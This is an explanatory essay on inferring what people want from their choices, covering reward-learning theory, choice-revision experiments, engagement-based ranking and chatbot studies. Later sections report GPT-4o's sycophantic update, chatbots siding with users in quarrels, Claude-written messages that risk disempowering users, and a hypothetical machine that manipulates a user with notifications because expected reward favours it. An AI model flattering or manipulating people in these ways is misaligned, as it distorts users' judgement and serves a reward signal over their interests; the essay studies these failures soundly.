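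A limit of this kind can still be too loose to help. Suppose we know that the gap between Ben's snacks is between −0.85 and 0.85, and we leave a temptation of 1.5 out of the model. The divergence is then about 0.27 and *c* is about 0.08, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 6.7. But any two gaps in that range differ by at most 1.7, so the squared error can't exceed 2.9 anyway. Although the theorem applies to Ben, it doesn't rule out getting his preference backwards.

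Hong and colleagues found no sudden jumps in error in their experiments. One used a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad, and the machine inferred the pad's position from how they flew. Ten people played, and many crashed too early because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers changed the machine's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these people, its estimates of the position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the machine had only one number to estimate and was already given the players' goal of landing.

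### Which errors each assumption can survive

Skalse and Abate are much less optimistic. They judge an inferred reward function by whether it would rank policies in the right order, or at least identify the best ones. They object to measuring the error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. For example, rewards of 1 and 2 for two snacks express the same preference as rewards of 100 and 200, even though the numbers are far apart. Swapping rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 reverses the preference but barely changes the numbers.

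They apply this test to perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality, and a variant called maximum causal entropy, in which people balance getting reward against keeping their behaviour random.

| Assumption | What a person's full policy reveals if the assumption is true | Errors that leave the ranking of policies intact |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank | None |
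| Boltzmann rationality | The ranking of all policies | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can tolerate more errors if we only need to know which policy is best. Under the exact conditions in Theorem 56, the person doesn't have to follow the exponential formula, but she must take every available action at least occasionally and take the best action most often in each situation. These conditions allow for many mistakes, but they exclude Ben if he is tempted, because he takes the worse snack on most days.

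The assumption of perfect rationality makes no allowance for error. An example from *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) shows how fragile this assumption is. A captain can sail to port A, which is worth 10 to him, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. The route to A runs close to shark-infested waters, and he would lose 100 by straying into them. He is tired and knows he might steer badly, so he heads for B, where small errors won't matter.

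An observer who assumes that captains never make errors will consider only rewards that make this route the best one. That excludes the captain's true rewards, because under them a captain who steered perfectly would go to A. Observing more voyages cannot correct the mistake. Çelikok and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the observer knows the captain's policy exactly. They propose a different set of candidate rewards for people who allow for their own limits, but to use it, the observer has to know what kind of limit the person has.

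### Moving to a new situation

All of Skalse and Abate's guarantees concern a machine that uses the rewards in the same environment where it learned them. Suppose a woman buys tickets in a raffle where one ticket in ten wins. A ticket might be worth 1 to her whether it wins or loses, or a winning ticket might be worth 9,010 and a losing one −1,000, which also averages out at 1. She would behave the same way in either case. But if only 9 tickets in 100 win, a ticket is still worth 1 to her in the first case and about −99 in the second.

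The same trick works with time if we add a bonus of 900 today and a penalty of 1,000 tomorrow to whatever someone does. If she values tomorrow at 90 per cent of today, the bonus and penalty cancel out and her behaviour doesn't change. If she values it at 89 per cent, she is 10 better off.

Skalse and Abate prove that these examples are typical. They measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Under each of the three assumptions, any observed behaviour can be explained equally well by reward functions that differ by 1 in the new environment. A slight change to the probabilities in a single situation is enough, as is a slight change to the discount factor in any environment where actions make a difference. They also find that slightly misjudging the person's discount factor, or how she thinks the world works, can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

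This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who prove that small errors of the same two kinds have limited effects. Much of the disagreement appears to come from the reward functions each paper considers. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown, such as the position of a landing pad, and their theorem assumes that one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including that of the woman who would lose 1,000 every time her ticket didn't win.

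Most people would dismiss that woman as absurd, and a designer could make a machine do the same by limiting it to plausible wants. This limit is another assumption, and it is safest where we already know roughly what people want. We know that a player wants to land the spacecraft somewhere, but we know much less about what someone wants from a career or a marriage. There, the list of plausible wants would be long, and the designer's own views would affect what was on it.

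### Where the methods stand

In 2024, Skalse and Abate reported that most methods still relied on one of three standard assumptions. They think completely removing misspecification will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow settings. Some researchers have begun to replace the assumption of near-perfect rationality with weaker ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in 2026 for people who are still finding out what they like.

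The experimental evidence is also narrower than the theory, since Shah and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both tested their methods only on simulated people. Rawat describes this as a general difference between two research cultures, in which economists usually have to work with whatever data they can get from people's lives, while reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally been able to generate millions of examples from a simulator.

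Simulations are convenient here, but more importantly, they let an experimenter check whether a machine has inferred someone's wants correctly. She knows what a simulated navigator wants because she wrote its reward function. Chan and colleagues point out that with real people, she would have to infer their wants from what they do or say about themselves, and if she were wrong about their biases, she would be checking the machine's answers against incorrect ones.

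## Can second thoughts, words or mental processes settle what choices leave open?

We can't directly observe a real person's reward function, but we can ask her to reconsider a choice, ask her what she wants, or study what happens in her brain while she chooses.

Changing one's mind and answering questions are behaviour, so Theorem 1, the proof that any behaviour fits any reward function, covers them too. Even if an observer could predict every time Clara would change her mind and everything she would say about snacks, they would still need an assumption to infer which snack she prefers. The evidence is useful only if that assumption is easier to accept than a direct guess about her tastes. The theorem doesn't cover what happens inside her brain, but inferring her preferences from that also requires an assumption.

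### Savage corrects himself

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some gambles. Savage's choices broke the rules of his own theory. He later described the problem with these figures, which assume that someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
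| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because it would make him rich for certain. He also preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the prize was five times as large and the chance of winning only slightly smaller. According to *The Noble Savage* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, over half of the people Allais asked and about a third of the blogger's own students shared both preferences.

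Expected utility theory can't accommodate both choices, a problem known as the *Allais paradox*. Let winning nothing have a value of 0, winning $2,500,000 a value of 1, and winning $500,000 a value of *u*. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have *u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, or 0.11*u* > 0.10. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have 0.10 > 0.11*u*. No value of *u* satisfies both conditions.

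The table shows why Savage thought he had gone wrong. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so by his *sure-thing principle* they shouldn't affect his choice. Without the last column, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote, "I have corrected an error."

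In a passage quoted in The Big Questions, he compared himself to a man who is tempted to add a radio to the car he is buying but realises that he would never spend $93.85 on one if he already had the car.

But Savage could also have made his choices consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Both corrections satisfy the sure-thing principle. He decided between them by imagining a simpler choice, between an outright gift of $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. The $500,000 is certain there, as it was in the first pair, so someone who gave too much weight to certainty would have reached the same answer.

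He may also have made no error. If he took Gamble 2 and drew ticket 1, he would know that he had given up a guaranteed fortune. If he took Gamble 4 and lost, he would probably have lost anyway. Someone who minds this difference can say that winning nothing is worse in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, much as Nora might say that $5 is worth less to her if she has to give up a mug to get it.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's reasoning against the philosopher John Broome, who criticised arguments that assume people can come to meet the requirements of rationality by reasoning. Even if Savage could do this, he may have formed a new preference while thinking, so it doesn't follow that he had preferred Gamble 3 all along.

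### Does everyone agree with him on reflection?

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then showed each of them an argument against their choice. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their answers, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

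The group was small and no real money was at stake. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a later replication in which people again kept breaking the principle after reading Savage's argument. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that if people deliberately keep breaking a rule, the rule may be the wrong standard for judging them.

A subject who reads an argument from an experimenter may agree with it out of embarrassment. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. The experimenters showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of consistent choice. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, subjects said whether they wanted the experimenters to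 apply it for them or preferred to choose for themselves. They were also shown the opposite of each rule, to catch people who would agree to anything. On average, about 85 per cent of subjects wanted each rule and about 10 per cent wanted its opposite.

The subjects then faced 33 choices between lotteries, designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had asked for a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who hadn't asked for it, a difference that could easily be chance.

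Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject every case in which their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had asked for. The subject could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of the decisions, including the original ones, could determine what the subject earned.

One of the six rules, *independence*, is closely related to Savage's principle. It requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it when the experimenter mixes both with the same third lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment on this rule with 500 people online.

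| How people dealt with a conflict | All six rules, laboratory | Independence, laboratory | Independence, online | Opposite of independence, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the first column that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and one of the six rules, they changed the choices 79 per cent of the time. When they resolved a conflict with one of the opposite rules, they usually dropped the rule.

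The last two columns are a problem for this conclusion, at least for independence. The online subjects were as willing to revise their choices to fit a deliberately silly rule as to fit the sensible one. Perhaps they were confused, or liked to stick to whatever rule they had agreed to. Either way, revising a choice to fit independence is weak evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

The online subjects also took a test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on it changed their lotteries in 36 per cent of conflicts with independence and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. People who did well changed their lotteries in 27 per cent and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into a correlation, but we would expect the opposite result if careful thought led people to Savage's view.

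Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. People were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some of the other rules there may have been too little data to tell, since only seven conflicts involved the opposite of the simplest rule, which is to make the same choice each time. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may not see why their choices break the harder rules, even after an explanation. If so, leaving a conflict alone doesn't show that someone stands by both decisions.

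They then ran an experiment with 451 people on the rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives. People again favoured the rule over its opposite, though by a smaller margin than in the original experiment. According to this rule, someone who picks the apple when she could have an apple, an orange or nothing should also pick the apple when the orange has gone. Erna, the polite guest who wouldn't take the last piece of fruit, breaks the rule. She might well endorse it for lotteries and correct her choices to fit it, but that would be no reason to make her take the last apple.

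### Why should the later choice count for more?

Nielsen and Rehbeck answer that the person has strictly more information the second time, because she sees her rule and her choices side by side. This is convincing if she misread a lottery or overlooked something. But she usually learns nothing new about the lotteries, only that her decisions conflict, and knowing that isn't enough to decide which one to give up.

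In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a procedure that relies less on rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, pointed out where the students' choices conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted almost all the standard axioms better. But pointing out inconsistencies encourages people to remove them, so it is hard to tell whether the students discovered what they wanted or just made their answers consistent.

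Whether people revise their choices also depends on when they get the chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise a choice, and 40 per cent at the last. That difference could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent, probably because people were getting tired.

To rank the revised choice above the original, we have to assume that a person's judgement has more authority when she can see what it conflicts with. This is among the easier normative assumptions to accept, partly because she makes the correction herself. But it doesn't help when she leaves the conflict unresolved, as people did in over a third of cases.

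Researchers who study self-control usually give more weight to the *earlier* choice. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave a randomly chosen group an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their apps, starting the next day. Over twelve weeks, people with the tool spent about 22 minutes a day less (about 16 per cent) on social media, web browsers and video. Like the gamblers' panic button, a limit that people choose to set is better evidence than a survey answer.

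Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. To get this figure, they treat what a person would choose in advance as what she really wants, and anything beyond it as temptation. Suppose a woman sets a limit of half an hour on Monday, and on Tuesday evening wishes she could go on chatting to a friend. She was calmer on Monday, but by Tuesday she has learned that her friend is upset and that her own evening is free. Monday's choice should count if we trust people more when they are calm, but Tuesday's should if we trust them more when they are better informed. This conflict didn't arise in the lottery experiments, because people revising their choices were both calm and better informed.

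### Telling a machine what you want

People could also tell a machine what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with letting the machine infer it from their choices. In their experiment, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, and gave one the person's choices and the other the instructions. The subjects then made their own choices from the new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the agents' choices.

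The agents that had seen people's choices matched 74 per cent of those people's new choices, and the agents that had read their instructions matched 71 per cent. The choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and the instructions for 28 per cent, with no difference for 27 per cent.

These gaps are small, and an agent that knew nothing about the person already matched 65 per cent. Two past choices from the more difficult pairs were as useful as the written instructions. People seem to have trouble finding the right words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed those instructions matched 73 per cent. People also had little idea which method suited them. Of those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better agent, which is statistically no better than chance.

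Ellis and Huang measured success by whether an agent predicted what the person went on to choose, which can't show whether that choice was a mistake. Suppose Dan writes, "Always take the lottery that pays more on average", and means it, but misjudges the averages in one of the new pairs and takes the worse lottery. On that pair, an agent that has picked up his habit of misjudging averages scores higher than one that follows his instructions.

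The measure counts whatever Dan picks when left to himself as what he wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck would have shown him the conflict and asked him about it. The two experiments treat the same behaviour in opposite ways. Some of Ellis and Huang's lotteries tested for reversals like Savage's. The more reversals a person made, the harder their choices were to predict, especially from instructions. An agent scored better if it reproduced the reversals, although the person might have wanted to correct them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's words and choices diverge, for instance because they are impatient, it may be unclear what they truly prefer.

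Someone still has to decide what an agent should do when a person's words and choices conflict. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's instructions and their choices, and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think the companies' different training methods explain the difference. If so, whether an agent follows Dan's words or his habits depends partly on which company's model he uses.

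### Have language models absorbed our judgements about mistakes?

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, shared assumptions let people infer what others want. Nobody has managed to state these assumptions explicitly, but people often reveal them in writing. They complain that they only ate the cake because they were tired, warn a friend that he is marrying for the wrong reasons, or explain in a review why they regret buying a sofa. A language model trained to predict such text may learn what people generally consider a mistake.

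This wouldn't contradict Theorem 1. The text supplies judgements as well as behaviour, and it helps only if we assume that people mostly mean what they write and are mostly right about it. That assumption resembles the principle of charity, applied to millions of writers.

Ellis and Huang's agents, given no personal information, matched 65 per cent of people's choices, when guessing would have matched 50 per cent. This is a hint that models have learned something about how people go wrong, but a model could do as well by always picking the lottery with the higher average payoff.

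In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues ran a more direct test. They asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles, and compared the predictions with a large set of real choices. The models' predictions greatly overstated how consistently people maximise their average winnings. The researchers then asked the models to infer what a person wanted from that person's choices. The models' inferences largely matched those of human judges, because the judges also tended to assume that other people choose rationally.

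So the models had learned how people interpret each other, including a mistake people make in doing so. The newer models that have replaced them may predict choices better. That would correct the mistake about how people behave, but we still wouldn't know which of their choices to count as errors.

A language model might well label Clara's afternoon chocolate a lapse, since people write far more about resisting chocolate than about resisting apples. That is a reasonable first guess about a stranger, but it reflects how common each story is in the model's training text, and Clara may fit the rarer one. The people who wrote that text also disagree with each other, and a model trained mostly on American text would probably lean towards American explanations.

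Language models may still be a real advance on earlier methods, which needed a programmer to list people's biases. A model can draw on judgments that almost everyone shares, for example that a tourist who steps in front of a bus wasn't trying to get hit. It helps much less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### Alice calls

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which we could learn what someone wants by looking at how she reaches her decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has two kings, and the cards on the table are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

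Alice may want Bob's money and call because she has worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or she may want Bob himself and hope to charm him by letting him win a lot of money. In that case, she has taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and she calls because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but in both cases Alice is acting rationally given what she believes about Bob's cards.

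Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version of Alice:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What the program uses | Her own cards and the table | Bob's behaviour |
| What it calculates | Her chance of winning | Her chance of winning |
| When it calls | If the chance is above 50% | If the chance is below 50% |

Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, if the labels were accurate. But labels don't affect what a program does. If we renamed "chance of winning" as "chance that Bob will fall in love", the program would make the same decisions. A brain has no labels at all. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with an old question in philosophy and computer science about how a symbol inside a system comes to mean anything.

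We can make progress by finding out what a signal responds to and what it leads to. If a pattern of activity in Alice's brain gets stronger when she is dealt better cards, but doesn't change with Bob's behavior, we can reasonably treat it as her estimate from the cards.

This still doesn't fully settle what she wants, because neither program contains a line that states her goal. We infer that the first Alice wants money because a person who wanted money would call when she expected to win. But an Alice who wanted to lose and had got the comparison backwards would run the same program. To rule out that possibility, we have to assume that people's thinking generally suits their aims.

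That assumption is much easier to accept now that we know Alice expects to win, because one of the two explanations requires her to make an absurd blunder. When we could see only the call, she was perfectly sensible under both.

We could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work for a real person, but point out that we already rely on a great many normative assumptions whenever we interpret people this way.

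### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that real brains contain a division of this sort, between wanting and liking, although we normally expect people to want what they like. In rats, he measured wanting by the effort they made to get food and liking by their facial reactions to taste. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and newborn babies make similar faces.

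In experiments described in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they still licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. In an earlier experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated another part of rats' brains with an electric current, which made the rats eat greedily but show no more signs of pleasure than usual.

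An observer who saw only what these rats chose would have wrongly concluded that the first group didn't enjoy sugar and that the second group loved their food.

Something similar seems to happen in people. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and many stop gambling when the doctor reduces the dose. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use can make the brain's wanting system oversensitive, so that addicts crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. If they are right, this would support Bernheim and Rangel's decision to ignore what addicts choose when something reminds them of the drug.

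The meaning of these signals is better established than that of most brain activity. Rats' faces change in ways that make sense if they express pleasure. For instance, a rat that badly needs salt starts to lick its lips at salty water it would normally reject. We are still inferring a feeling from behaviour, but this behaviour doesn't depend on how well the rat pursues its goals.

To use this evidence to help someone, we would also have to assume that liking matters more than wanting. That is a natural view of a starving rat or a compulsive gambler. As a general rule, it amounts to the theory that pleasure is what makes a life go well, which many people reject. A man may sit with his dying father every evening without enjoying it or feeling any pull towards the hospital, and still be sure that he is doing what he most wants.

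A brain scan might one day show that Clara craves her five o'clock chocolate but hardly enjoys it, and that she would enjoy an apple more. The scan would be much better evidence than her choices are that she is an apple lover who gives in to temptation. But she might reply that her grandmother used to give her chocolate at five and that she wouldn't swap it for a snack she enjoyed more, and nothing in the scan would show that she was wrong.

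## What happens when AI systems treat users' choices as their interests?

The company behind a video app knows far less about its users than Clara's friends know about her. It records what each person clicks on, how long she watches and sometimes how she rates it, and uses this record to decide what to show her next. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of reaction, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Companies call such reactions *engagement*. Ranking by engagement relies on the assumption that people want to see whatever they react to, which is a form of revealed preference.

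### One stream of clicks, two selves

When a party guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, the host may not know whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or she may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of people on social media. They assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, so if users in the model end up unhappy, greed can't be the cause.

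In the model, a user watches videos one after another and has two selves. After each video, there is a probability *p* that her impulsive self is hooked, in which case she watches the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to go on. It gets an average value *v* from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each video also takes up time that she could have spent on something worth *W*. On average:

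Videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Value to the reflective self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she'd had enough. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and won't if it expects the total value to be negative.

Suppose each video Leila wants is worth 3 to her, her time is worth 1 per video, and *q* is 0.8. She then wants five videos on average, and each leaves her better off by 2. The company starts choosing videos that are harder to stop watching but no better.

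| Probability that a video hooks her (*p*) | Videos watched | Value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Down to the fourth row, Leila watches more and more, and the company may conclude that she likes the app more and more. Then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the value of *p* that keeps a user watching longest leaves her with no benefit. Leila reaches this point at fifteen videos.

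The company also can't tell from the length of her visits why they are getting longer. She would still watch nine videos if she really wanted nine because they held her interest for longer, without any of them hooking her. The value to her would then be 18 instead of 6.

Videos that are hard to stop watching aren't always bad for Leila. If the more gripping videos are also somewhat better, with *v* rising from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises towards 1, she does best when *p* is about 0.55, where her visit is worth about 11.5. Engagement can also mislead when a user isn't acting on impulse. Someone fixing a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos because the app never showed them the short one that would have been enough.

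In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but don't show, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Allcott and colleagues made a similar assumption when they estimated how much phone use was due to temptation. Leila might disagree and say that the videos she hadn't planned to watch were the best part of her evening.

### What Twitter showed and what users wanted

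Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out whether people want what a ranking system shows them. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, using a browser extension that hid them during collection, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

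Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it, so at least for political tweets, the ranking that increased people's time on the site chose tweets they said they liked less.

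The tweets the ranking selected also expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more hostile to people on the other side of politics, and left readers feeling worse about that side.

The standard here is what users say when asked about one tweet at a time. To see what a feed based on that standard would look like, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted. These selections were less angry and less partisan than the tweets selected by the ranking, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

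People's considered answers were no more open-minded than their clicks, though we might have expected them to be. Perhaps they would have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more to choose from, since the ranking had selected about half of the tweets. Or perhaps they don't want to read their opponents, in which case a designer who thinks they should is appealing to something other than their wishes. The study also covered only one period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

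### The update that flattered people

Chatbots learn from ratings as well as from how long people use them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

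OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. That was an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

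Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI judged the GPT‑4o update by its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. The testers knew this document well, but they also relied on their own taste. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update also drew on feedback from users after the release, so we can't conclude that users approved of the model and OpenAI overruled them. A person may give a compliment a thumbs-up and still object when the model calls every idea she has brilliant. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy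 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Do people prefer flattery that serves them badly?

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the other changes in an update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery was. From an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, they took 2,000 posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by other members. Across eleven AI models, an average of 51 per cent of the responses to these posts described the writer as not at fault.

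The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a quarrel of their own and discuss it with a chatbot. Half the chatbots were designed to take the user's side. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read about invented quarrels gave similar results, with larger effects on their judgement.

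For the invented quarrels, the standard was again the forum's verdict, which had gone against the person the participants had to imagine being. The real quarrels are harder to judge because nobody outside had ruled on them. The researchers chose quarrels similar to those in the forum posts, but some participants may have been right not to apologise. As with the mugs, comparing the groups doesn't show which one judged correctly.

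Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering chatbots mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and were less likely to discuss that person's point of view. A user who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants to understand it, so an answer that leaves out the other person's side serves her own aims badly, whoever was right. She may still rate the answer highly because she can't see what is missing.

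### Handing over decisions

People sometimes ask a chatbot to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could *disempower* someone, meaning lead her to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really hers, or to actions that didn't fit her values. For instance, someone who values a forest but is too busy to write to the council about a plan to clear it might send a chatbot-drafted letter that doesn't express her view.

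The most common severe risk, distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. In other conversations, it called people who weren't present "toxic" or "narcissistic".

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. Companies use these models in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Although its makers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answers higher.

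The researchers judged disempowerment by the user's own values, which a single conversation rarely reveals. They therefore assessed the *potential* for disempowerment and didn't claim that most of these users had suffered it. They acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Someone who hates writing letters may be delighted to have help and never regret it.

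A few users gave better evidence of their interests. After sending messages written by Claude, they came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They were judging their earlier choices by their own values, after seeing how things turned out. Hindsight can mislead people if a reasonable message happened to get a bad reply, but "it wasn't me" is a complaint about the message itself. We don't know how many other users felt this way without saying so, or how many were glad of the help.

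### Changing what people do and calling it what they want

AI systems can also change people's behaviour and then misread the result. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements for a product, records that they buy it, and infers that they like it.

They describe this with a simple model. Suppose a machine can leave Omar alone, in which case he spends his evenings practising the guitar as well as he can. Or it can send him a stream of manipulative notifications, after which he also taps coloured gems on his phone for a few minutes a day. The machine knows in advance what he would do in either case. Three explanations fit:

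- Omar acts rationally in both cases. He wants only to play the guitar if the machine leaves him alone, but he wants gems once the notifications have started.
- Omar only ever wants to play the guitar, and the notifications have taken control of his behaviour.
- The notifications have taken control of his behaviour, but by coincidence they make him do exactly what he would want in that situation.

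Omar's behaviour rules out only the explanation that he is always rational and never wants gems. Most of us find the second explanation by far the most believable. We can suppose that the machine also rates it most likely, and gives a probability of just 1 per cent to the possibility that Omar really wants gems after the notifications.

A machine that maximises expected reward may send them anyway. Suppose that Omar's evenings are worth 60 out of 100 to him if the machine leaves him alone, whichever explanation is true. If it sends the notifications and he really does come to want gems, his evenings are worth 100, because gems are so easy to get. If he still wants only the guitar, they are worth 59.8, because the tapping takes little time from his practice. The expected value of sending the notifications is therefore:

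0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2

This is more than 60, so the machine sends them, although it puts the probability that Omar wants gems at only 1 per cent. It would send them at any probability above about half a per cent. If the tapping took away 10 points' worth of practice instead of 0.2, the probability would have to exceed 20 per cent. But the machine can choose which habit to give him, and it will look for one that is easy to satisfy and does little damage to what he probably wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God even if his existence is improbable, because the reward would be so great.

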